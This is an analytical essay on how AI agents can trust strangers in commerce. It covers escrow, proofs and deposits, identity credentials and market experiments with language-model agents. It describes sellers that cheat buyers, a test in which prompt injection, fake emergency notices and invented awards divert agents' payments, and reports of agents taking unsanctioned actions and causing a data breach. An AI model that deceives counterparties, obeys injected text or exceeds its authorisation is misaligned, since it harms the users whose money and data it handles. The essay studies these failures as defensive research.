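Escrow refunds the price, but it can't undo the harm from instructions hidden in a seller's messages. If a dishonest seller uses them to extract data worth $200, the buyer still needs p to be above 0.98. If the agent never had access to that data, the threshold would go back to 0.2.

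Hu and Rong recommend treating everything an agent receives as hostile, and everything it produces as untrusted until something has checked it. As in AP2, ordinary code would enforce the rules. It could refuse any payment above $25 or to an unapproved address, whatever the model proposed after reading the seller's message. Each task would get its own narrow permissions, which would expire soon afterwards. If the agent started behaving oddly, the system would cut it off automatically.

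Designers could also restrict the messages agents exchange. ARIA leaves open whether they should, or whether agents can safely talk to strangers in ordinary language. A form with a number for the price and a date for delivery leaves little room for hidden instructions, but it also makes haggling difficult, and a tightly restricted agent may be too limited to be worth using.

These limits are attractive because they need no cooperation from the stranger, but they can't ensure that a permitted message is true. A false price in the price field gets through, and so does a bad recommendation if the user asked for recommendations. Sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which agents run, can also have security flaws.

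### Proof and stake by default

Hu and Rong want platforms to enforce their rule that evidence should increase with the possible harm, a principle they call "trustless-by-default". If an agent tries something riskier than its current permissions cover, the platform stops it until it provides stronger evidence, up to proofs and deposits ("stake"). Credentials would help establish which agents are eligible, and ratings would help choose among them, but a good rating would never replace a proof. ERC-8004's validation registry could record the results of these checks if its developers bring it back.

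Combining proof with stake makes sense because each helps with the other's main weakness. Deposits need objective evidence of misconduct, which proofs can provide. Proofs are expensive, but a deposit means the buyer doesn't have to check everything. Suppose a seller of two-cent files gains 1.5 cents by cheating and forfeits a $1 deposit if caught. If the buyer inspects one file in fifty at random and detects any bad file it inspects, the seller's expected loss from cheating is two cents, more than the gain. If each inspection costs ten cents, the average cost is 0.2 cents per file, which is within the buyer's half-cent margin.

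A deposit won't stop someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't mind losing the money. An agent can also choose to prove only its good actions, so the rules must specify in advance which actions need proof.

Hu and Rong accept hardware attestation as evidence for high-stakes actions, while ARIA suggests secure hardware mainly for lower stakes and cryptography for higher ones. ARIA's division seems safer when the stranger owns the machine. But full proofs are still too limited for many high-stakes tasks. For those, attestation with a large deposit may be the best option.

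### Where checking stops working

This approach works only if someone can recognise a bad result in time. Buyers often can't judge legal advice, a security review or a long-range forecast even after they receive it, and an inspector may do no better. If the inspector passes every bad result, the $1 fee is wasted and the threshold rises to 0.84. The case for vetting the seller is strongest for these services.

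An agent may also follow a bad rule. Proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment", in Hu and Rong's phrase. A lender's agent could prove that it applied the same formula to every applicant even if the formula was unfair.

Protecting the two parties to a contract does not protect everyone else. ARIA warns that agents with good cryptographic tools might collude against humans. Two sellers that can't trust each other usually struggle to keep prices high, because each gains by undercutting the other. Binding commitments would let them keep prices high, and their customers would pay more.

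Removing intermediaries altogether is harder than ARIA's description of its contracts suggests. Someone has to judge the file in escrow, make the secure chip, and write and check the proof software. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and running code match, and Help Net Security notes that people have to check this by hand. These intermediaries have less power than a platform that decides who may trade, but a flaw in one widely used chip or program could expose everyone who relies on it at once.

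### The Arena

ARIA plans to test these tools against people with a reason to break them. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, the Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and "red teams" will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA.

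The call for proposals describes an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and a £1 million grand prize each season. It proposes scoring agents on usefulness (whether they complete their tasks) and security (whether they keep to their security policies). Scoring both is important because an agent could do well on security alone by refusing every offer.

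The Arena could show how often these protections fail under attack, which Hu and Rong's comparison of designs can't. Prize money will attract capable attackers, though perhaps not those who would target real bank accounts. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, according to the archived call for partners on its *Scaling Trust* funding page, but now expects it to go live in early 2027.

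## Does a verified identity predict good conduct?

The arguments for public identity and for intermediaries both depend on the assumption that agents with a verified party behind them behave better, on average, than agents without one. This could be due to sorting, if dishonest sellers avoid identifying themselves, or deterrence, if identified sellers fear the consequences of cheating. A buyer who infers from a credential that the seller is probably honest is usually relying on sorting.

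Suppose the buyer of the $20 data file starts with a 0.7 probability that the seller is honest, and needs 0.8. If 90% of honest sellers and 10% of dishonest ones hold a credential, finding that this seller has it raises the probability to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

If 60% of dishonest sellers hold the credential, the probability that a seller who holds it is honest rises only to 0.78, and the buyer still shouldn't buy. Honest sellers may also see little need for a credential, perhaps because their customers already know them. If only 30% of honest sellers get one while 60% of dishonest sellers do, the probability falls to 0.54.

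| Honest sellers with the credential | Dishonest sellers with it | p if this seller has it | p if this seller lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the buyer would do better with a seller who lacks the credential. The quality of the cryptography does not affect any of these figures.

Nobody can fill in this table for AI agents yet, but there are data on three older credentials.

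### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that often skipped its checks, let websites display a seal if they met its rules on personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. It used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited each one. The software entered a different email address in every sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the sites' downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

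By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. Such evidence would lower the data buyer's estimate from 0.7 to 0.51.

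Edelman blames lax certification. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own reports, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had revoked only two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The seal also seems to have attracted worse sites as it became better known. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of TRUSTe's whole membership in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that each site's conduct had stayed the same.

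TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures don't show whether the applicants it turned away were the dishonest ones. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which a site could follow while sending people hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But users probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, and in that sense it was misleading.

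BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among the 287 it had certified in Edelman's sample. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have handled complaints satisfactorily. With so few sites, the better result could be luck, and the difference is not statistically significant in his regressions. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 seals before closing to new applicants. Careful checks may well make a credential informative, but they need funding.

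### Certificates on phishing sites

The certificate behind a browser's padlock is a closer match for the agent identity schemes based on domain names. It lets the browser encrypt the connection and confirms that the site's owner controls the domain. Phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords, can get one too, because their owners do control their domains.

CircleID's *Half of Phishing Sites in the Wild Have SSL Certificates* (2018) reports that the share of phishing sites with encryption rose from 25% to 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2018. Two years later it was 80%, compared with 66.8% of all websites, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG)'s *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2020). APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) shows the share levelling off at 83% in early 2021.

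If 66.8% of honest sites and 80% of phishing sites have a certificate, then finding one lowers the buyer's probability that a site is honest from 0.7 to 0.66. This result is rough because the two percentages come from surveys that used different methods. Intelligent CIO Europe reports a lower estimate from the security company F5, that 72% of phishing sites had a certificate in 2020. At that rate, a certificate would be almost uninformative instead of slight evidence against the site.

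Most of the phishers had the cheapest kind of certificate, for which the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain. APWG's *Phishing Attacks Rise in the Third Quarter of 2020* calls this the weakest form of validation. The certificates correctly showed control of the domain, but users often mistakenly took the padlock to mean that a site was legitimate, as *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* points out.

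Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance uses the padlock to argue the opposite. In an article that Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* summarises, he says the padlock gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with their card number, and he wants a shared standard to do the same for agents. He is probably right that online shopping needed encryption to grow, but encryption protects a card number from eavesdroppers, not from a dishonest shop.

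### Signed robocalls

Scammers often fake the number that appears on the phone of the person they call. Under the US caller-ID standard STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Grade A means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. Grade C usually means it has no relationship with whoever started the call, for example because the call came from abroad.

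The company that signs a call also grades it, and many companies grade too generously. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telecoms regulator, collects evidence of this. In one company's data, 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice.

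Still, an A can be informative even if half of illegal calls have one, as long as legal calls have it more often. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on data from hundreds of phone companies that use its call-screening software, suggests that they do. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, but 1.6% of those with an A and 7.8% of those with a C. Evidence as strong as that A would take the data buyer from 0.7 to about 0.83, which is just enough. (Some robocalls are legal, so this is only an approximate measure of misconduct.)

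Signers differ widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, about the same as for signed calls in general. An A from these companies is very weak evidence of good conduct. But the signature shows which company gave the grade, so a careful recipient can discount it. The identity is therefore most useful for looking up the signer's record.

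### Where the comparison with agents fails

These cases are good evidence that dishonest parties will get a credential if it is cheap and other people trust it, but weaker evidence about how often agents with a verified identity will cheat.

Some of the differences favour agents. Software can check exactly what a credential covers and assume nothing more, whereas people misread padlocks. A phishing site can do its damage within hours of getting a certificate, but a buyer's agent could insist on an identity with a year of history and verify that history in DNSid's log. Only 54.8% of calls in TransNexus's data still had a signature when they arrived, partly because older telephone equipment can't carry one. Agents dealing with each other over the internet don't have this problem.

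A credential is also less informative about agents because an honest company can run an agent that exceeds its instructions, and even a thorough check of the company won't reveal this. The phishers and the worst of the robocallers meant to deceive people, so a perfect check of their character would have caught them.

### Well-known developers, unauthorised actions

In the summer of 2026, systems from leading AI developers took unauthorised actions against outside parties. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8% of runs). The rate in ordinary commerce may be very different, and this result doesn't show whether agents from unknown developers behave any worse.

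Biometric Update reports that in September, Spain's data protection agency announced its first notification of a data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The agent used a well-known language model and gained the ability to change personal data and see invoices. The same article notes that OpenAI has published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models over six months.

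So a known developer did not guarantee good conduct. Knowing the developer may not even help distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones, because both can rent the same model. Knowing which company runs the agent should help more, since that company chooses the agent's instructions and permissions, but knowing this wouldn't have ruled out actions that nobody instructed the agent to take.

### The argument for intent over identity

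Several writers conclude that the industry is working on the wrong problem. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the identity layer now being built to finding out who is knocking without knowing whether to let them in. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) argues that knowing which software made a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Flanagan also argues that a service can confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted that authority.

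Karl McGuinness, who writes about identity systems, made a more general version of the argument in *Identity as Infrastructure in the Agentic Era*, an episode of the podcast Resilient Cyber. He argued that existing controls were designed for a human who is present, works at human speed and can do only so much. Agents remove those limits, and he thinks stronger credentials and narrower permissions can't fully replace them. He sees the real problem as how to turn what a person approved into limited authority for an agent.

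The word "intent" here can mean either what the principal approved or whether the counterparty means to cheat. A seller can check what the principal approved to some extent, because a user can sign a limit of $25 for one file, as in AP2's mandates. But no one can verify from a signed statement whether the counterparty means to cheat, since a dishonest seller will also sign a promise to deliver. The argument therefore works well for a shop or bank that has to decide what a visiting agent may do. It works much less well for the buyer of the data file, who knows what she approved and wants to know whether the file is any good.

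The argument is also good for agents that go wrong without anyone intending it. An unsanctioned action falls outside what someone approved, so a system that enforces the approved limits could block it no matter who made the agent. A signed statement of those limits, without enforcement, won't stop an agent that has found another way in.

Flanagan adds that identifying agents can reduce the privacy of the people they act for. A traveller's agent might look for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline doesn't need to know all this, but someone could piece it together if several services share the same identifiers. This loss of privacy is harder to justify if identity does little to predict conduct.

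### Blame, exclusion and repair

The best reply is the advocates' original argument that public identity is mainly meant to let people work out afterwards who was responsible, stop dealing with them and recover what they lost. Flanagan herself thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. Biometric Update reports that Shikiar wants every action an agent takes to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

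A verified identity could be worthwhile on these grounds even if it didn't help buyers tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. Suppose both kinds of seller are equally likely to have one, so seeing it leaves the buyer's probability that the seller is honest at 0.7. She can break even at that probability if her average loss on a bad purchase is $11.67 instead of $20. Ignoring the cost of recovery, this would happen if a verified identity let her recover the full price from 42% of dishonest sellers. Courts won't achieve that rate for $20 purchases, but a card network might.

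Robocalls are the best test so far of whether identifying bad actors gets them excluded, and the results are mixed. In one analysis that the FCC cites, 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. The culprits seem to be identifiable, yet other companies often keep carrying their calls. Consumer advocates told the FCC that this happened with SK Teleco, even though investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls to it and told the companies involved. The FCC suspects that some companies don't look closely at their business partners because the traffic brings in revenue.

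Exclusion became more common once the FCC stepped in. Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026) reports that in November the FCC ordered all other phone companies to start blocking calls from eight companies within two days. Since January 2025, the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database, and phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there.

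There are signs that all this is helping. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026), scam and unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026, although only 42% of phone companies had fully installed the signing technology. But the average reported loss from a successful phone scam rose by nearly 8%, to $3,973. It's hard to know how much signing contributed to the decline in calls. Bercu (2025), who heads the industry's traceback group, credits progress to signing combined with call blocking, tracing and enforcement.

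This is somewhat discouraging for agents, because an open agent environment has no equivalent of the FCC that can order every website and agent to stop dealing with an offender within two days. If phone companies needed that order even though they knew who the offenders were, sellers and platforms that earn money from bad agents may need one too.

### What evidence would settle it

Edelman's design would work for agents. Researchers could follow many purchases from sellers with and without a verified identity, and ask someone who doesn't know which sellers are verified to judge what arrived. They would need to compare similar purchases, since verified sellers may take on larger or harder jobs that go wrong more often.

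This would show whether identity predicts conduct, but not whether it affects conduct. To test that, a marketplace could require sellers to verify their identity in some randomly chosen categories of goods before others. Cheating might then fall because existing sellers behaved better (deterrence) or because some of them left (sorting). If some left, researchers should check whether they had just moved to the categories without the requirement.

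Testing the reply about blame, exclusion and repair requires different measurements, such as the share of harmful acts that investigators trace to an accountable person or company, the time before other parties stop dealing with an offender, how often offenders return under a new name, and the share of losses that victims recover after subtracting what they spent to recover them. If victims of identified agents recover no more than victims of anonymous ones, the reply is wrong about repair, even if all the signatures are valid.

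## How well do current AI agents judge strangers?

Even a credential that most honest sellers hold and few dishonest ones do doesn't help an agent that ignores it. Advocates of identity, intermediaries and open reputation all assume that a buyer's agent will read the evidence about a seller and act on it sensibly. Advocates of checking the transaction instead assume less, but the agent still has to decide when a check is worth doing.

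Three research groups have tested parts of this assumption in simulated markets, and some field data come from a social network for agents. The results are fairly discouraging, but the market experiments used models that are now at least about a year old, so the findings may not apply to the agents people use today.

### Buyers who cannot tell what they needed

Economists use the term "credence goods" for services such as car repair, where the buyer often can't tell, even afterwards, whether an expensive repair was needed. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for credence goods in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every buyer and every seller.

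Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and each buyer then chose a seller or stayed out. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, an unsolved one was worth nothing, and staying out was worth 1.6.

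In the basic version, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this gets the 10 points half the time, so at a price of P she earns 5 − P on average. She should stay out if P is above 3.4.

When the market lasted only one round, sellers with no stated goal set a price of about 8 points for the expensive treatment. They planned to cheat every time, and no buyer bought anything. The buyers were right to stay away, but the market lost all the gains from honest trade.

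The buyers did worse when they could see which treatment they had received, so that sellers had to charge the matching price. Sellers with no stated goal now charged about 4 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earned 2 points on the cheap treatment and only 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to always provide the cheap one. A buyer who worked this out would expect to earn 5 − 4 = 1 point, less than by staying out. Yet every buyer bought. Other sellers, told to maximise their own payoff, charged 5 and 9. They earned 3 points either way, so they had nothing to gain by cheating, but no buyer approached them. Many of these sellers planned to cheat anyway, so the buyers were lucky to avoid them. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

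A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market. Sellers still overcharged when they could, but buyers no longer had to judge whether a seller would solve the problem.

### Why repeated dealing did not make sellers honest

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each set of conditions. Prices fell as sellers competed, and most buyers soon started buying, but most sellers kept cheating.

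The table compares these markets with a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played almost the same game. "Cheated" means the seller gave the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem. Sellers were either anonymous or recognisable from one round to the next.

| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
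|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated, anonymous sellers | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 2% |
| Cheated, recognisable sellers | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Cheated, anonymous sellers, treatment visible | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Cheated, recognisable sellers, treatment visible | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| Buyer's points per round, anonymous sellers | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.50 | 5.55 |
| Buyer's points per round, recognisable sellers | 0.94 | 2.87 | 0.87 | 4.42 |

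When sellers were recognisable, a buyer could have avoided the ones that had cheated it. The expensive treatment always worked, so a buyer whose problem remained unsolved could be certain that the seller had cheated. Each buyer's instructions also included a record of its past purchases and what it had earned from them.

Buyers came back whenever the price seemed low enough to them, but they accepted prices that were too high. Recognisable sellers that were maximising their own payoff received an average of 4.1 points per sale, well above the 3.4 at which a buyer who expects to be cheated should stay out. The four buyers in these markets earned a total of about 55 points over 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by never buying anything.

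Buyers who could recognise sellers did better in some markets and worse in others. With payoff-maximising sellers, recognition cut the buyers' total from 160 points to 55, but with sellers that had no stated goal, it raised the total from 103 to 184. This was a weak form of reputation, since buyers remembered only their own dealings and couldn't see each other's. Everyone also knew which round was the last, which in theory removes a selfish seller's reason to be honest in any round. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how public ratings, such as those in ERC-8004, would work.

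Human sellers cheated less than GPT-5.1 sellers that had no instructions to be fair, and less still when buyers could see the treatment and recognise the seller. Yet GPT-5.1 buyers often earned more than human buyers, mainly because sellers charged them less. Their purchases were also more concentrated, so one dishonest seller could do more damage. When sellers had no stated goal, those that attracted any buyers attracted about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets.

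The last column is perhaps the most important for someone dealing with a stranger. These sellers ran on the same model as the others, but a sentence telling them to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer made them honest. This is further evidence that a buyer learns very little from knowing which model a seller uses.

All the agents were also told to act as participants in an experiment and find a strategy for the game. This may have made cheating seem like a legitimate move, so a shop's agent with ordinary instructions might behave better.

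### Ratings that did not cost sellers any sales

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which buyers could see sellers' public ratings. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost its seller $4 and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6 instead of $4, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

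The sellers' instructions made profit their only goal and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked, but did not tell them to cheat. On average, 46 of the 357 sales in each run (13%) were fakes, with large differences between runs.

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers how they would act when reputation systems are weak. All of them said they would sell low quality in a final round, and 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. These figures probably overstate the problem because each question offered only two answers, and the identity question told sellers that they had already committed fraud, whether or not they had.

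In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a "warrant" to a product by putting down a deposit, set at $8 for products advertised as high quality. A buyer who received a fake could challenge the warrant for $1 and collect the deposit. Selling warranted fakes no longer pays once buyers challenge more than one in four, according to the earlier condition for a deposit, qD > g, with D = $8 and g = $2. Fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%), and buyers' total gains nearly doubled.

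The warrants had less effect when the researchers posted a warning about a price war in the sellers' message channel. Markets with warrants then had 8 fakes per run, and markets without them had about 10. With only five runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is much less informative about buyers' judgement, because every product sold, whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the large budgets they gave buyers in order to study sellers in isolation. But a large budget doesn't force anyone to buy from a seller with bad reviews. Buying most of the products was reasonable, since a buyer that stood to gain $4 from an honest seller or lose $4 to a dishonest one needed only a 50% chance of honesty to break even. Because the buyers bought every product, though, sellers never lost a sale over bad ratings. A purely selfish seller would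 therefore have cheated every time, so GPT-4o was considerably more honest than its incentives encouraged it to be.

### First offers and fake awards

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at buyers. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Most experiments involved Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, sent them questions, received priced offers and paid for one. The purchase had value only if it included everything the customer asked for.

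GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search had already found the three best matches. But the agents made worse decisions when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers received fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

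Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. Taking the first acceptable offer is harmless if all the sellers are equally good, but it is dangerous among strangers because a fraudster with no stock to check can usually reply fastest. Ordinary code may be able to fix part of the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the model in random order.

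To test whether agents could be manipulated, Bansal and colleagues added false or hostile text to some businesses' self-descriptions. The additions included invented awards and customer reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and fake system instructions telling agents to choose that business (prompt injection). The strongest prompt injection announced an emergency and claimed that rival restaurants were under FBI investigation.

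- Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of it, though strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini.
- GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable. Prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator, and invented awards and reviews worked well on the two small models.

Models that resisted manipulation did not necessarily compare offers carefully. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time.

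The invented awards worked because they were only text that the model had to accept or reject. If awards were signed credentials, ordinary code could reject the invented ones before they reached the model.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes strangers risky. Its agents never met the same business twice, so they couldn't learn from a bad purchase. The lies were also crude texts the researchers wrote in advance.

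### Moltbook

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days on Moltbook, a discussion forum only for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Of the attacks they identified, 31.9% used social engineering, meaning persuasion or deception, and 3.7% used prompt injection. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones.

This suggests that protecting agents against prompt injection alone would leave much of the problem unsolved. But engagement is a poor measure of bad judgement, since an agent that replies to warn others about a scam also counts as engaged. A better measure would be how many agents did what the attacker wanted.

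*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found somewhat more encouraging behavior. Agents objected when others broke a community's norms, and they usually withdrew from personal conflicts instead of escalating them. Reputation systems depend on agents withdrawing from offenders in roughly this way, which the GPT-5.1 buyers failed to do. However, an agent loses nothing by ending an argument, while avoiding a cheap seller means giving up an apparent bargain.

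It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post as any agent on the forum. Some of the apparent attackers and victims may therefore have been human. Agents on a forum also have much less at stake than agents spending their users' money.

### What developers tell their models

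Developers have written rules on whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A stranger's agent is normally not a principal.

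Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from anyone other than its principals as information, not as orders. If an email contains a request to forward a file, Claude should take the request into account and do what its principals would want. It should be considerate and cooperative towards other agents where appropriate, while using its own judgement about them. It should be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, such as the fake emergency notice in Magentic Marketplace.

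OpenAI has a similar system, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command. It determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. A message from a seller's agent would usually reach the model in one of these forms. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

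These rules are sensible, but they are mainly about not obeying strangers, and they give a model much less help in deciding how far to believe them. Much of the bad judgement in the experiments had nothing to do with obedience. For example, a restaurant that falsely claims 50,000 satisfied customers isn't giving an order, and an agent isn't following a stranger's instructions when it takes the first offer or keeps returning to a cheap seller that cheats.

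### Will better models solve the problem?

An optimist can argue that poor judgement is a temporary fault, like the spelling mistakes that spoiled credentials in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' prototype. The stronger models in Magentic Marketplace resisted tricks that fooled the weaker ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports further progress against prompt injection, although it still advises requiring human approval for every payment.

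This is probably right about crude manipulation, but it is less convincing about the credence goods market, where GPT-5.1 answered every comprehension question about the game correctly and then failed to apply that understanding. The bias towards first offers also affected both strong and weak models. Newer models may have overcome both faults, but these experiments can't show whether they have.

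A pessimist would reply that sellers will get better models too. Suppose a buyer's agent finds the messages of 90% of honest sellers convincing, but only 20% of dishonest ones. A convincing message then multiplies the odds of honesty by 4.5, so a buyer who started at even odds now has 4.5 to 1, above the 4 to 1 needed for the $20 file. If a better model makes 60% of dishonest sellers convincing, the same message multiplies the odds by only 1.5. And if honest and dishonest sellers write exactly the same things, no agent can tell them apart from their messages, however intelligent it is.

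The pessimist's argument is strongest when the evidence consists of words. Being more persuasive doesn't help a seller pass a signature check or a test that ordinary code runs on the file. It also doesn't give the seller a year of real sales, though the seller may find cleverer ways to fake them.

The three market experiments can't settle this, because none of them tested the same buyers against both weaker and stronger deceivers. Erlei and Meub used one model on both sides, as did Lei and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues used fixed texts for the lies in their manipulation test.

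An experiment that paired older and newer buyers with older and newer sellers in every combination would distinguish between the two views. The table gives invented results for the share of bad deals buyers accept.

| | Older sellers | Newer sellers, if better models solve the problem | Newer sellers, if deception keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older buyers | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Newer buyers | 10% | 12% | 40% |

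Newer buyers do much better against older sellers whether the optimist or the pessimist is right, so a test that upgrades only the buyers can't show which of them is. A test that upgrades both sides can, because the share falls from 40% to 12% if the optimist is right and stays at 40% if the pessimist is.

The market would also need honest sellers, because without them a buyer could do best by refusing every deal. Researchers should vary the evidence buyers receive, showing some only the sellers' messages and giving others verified credentials, ratings or deposits as well. This would show whether agents use such evidence and whether it still protects them against better liars. Buyers and sellers should use models from several developers, because a model may be unusually good or bad at detecting lies from a copy of itself.

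Much of the software already exists. Magentic Marketplace is open source, and Lei and colleagues designed their market so that other models can replace GPT-4o.

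## Are voluntary standards adopted and obeyed?

Credentials, signed requests, agent names and published ratings work only if one party produces them and another checks them, and usually no law requires either to do so. Even a standard that everyone has adopted can fail if people ignore it whenever obeying is against their interests.

### Signing and checking

Suppose an agent's operator can sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and a website can check the signatures. Each pays 1 to take part. If both take part, each gains 4, because the site can tell the real agent from impostors and gives it better access. If only one does, it loses the 1 it paid. The table lists the operator's payoff first.

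| | Site checks | Site doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator signs | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Operator doesn't sign | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither party gains by changing course alone. If both take part, either would lose 3 by dropping out, and if neither does, either would lose 1 by starting. Both prefer the outcome where both take part, but the web starts from the one where neither does.

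With many operators and sites, an operator profits from signing only if 4s > 1, where s is the share of sites that check signatures, so it should wait until more than a quarter of sites do. Likewise, a site should wait until more than a quarter of agents sign. Early adopters lose money until adoption passes these levels, after which it spreads by itself.

One large site can start adoption that would otherwise take a quarter of all sites, by refusing unsigned agents. Suppose access to all the sites its agents visit is worth 20 to an operator, and one site accounts for a share r of that value. If that site refuses unsigned agents, an operator that doesn't sign loses 20r, so signing is worthwhile once r exceeds 5%.

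### robots.txt

Since 1994, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to list which pages a bot may read. Many also ask bots to wait a set number of seconds between pages. The IETF made the convention an official internet standard in 2022, but bots are still not obliged to follow it. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that, according to material cited in the standard, the file is not a contract. A bot also chooses the name it gives to a website, so it can evade a rule for one name by using another name.

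Plenty of owners still use the file to keep AI companies out. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of sites ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% ban all bots. (Zyte sells scraping tools.)

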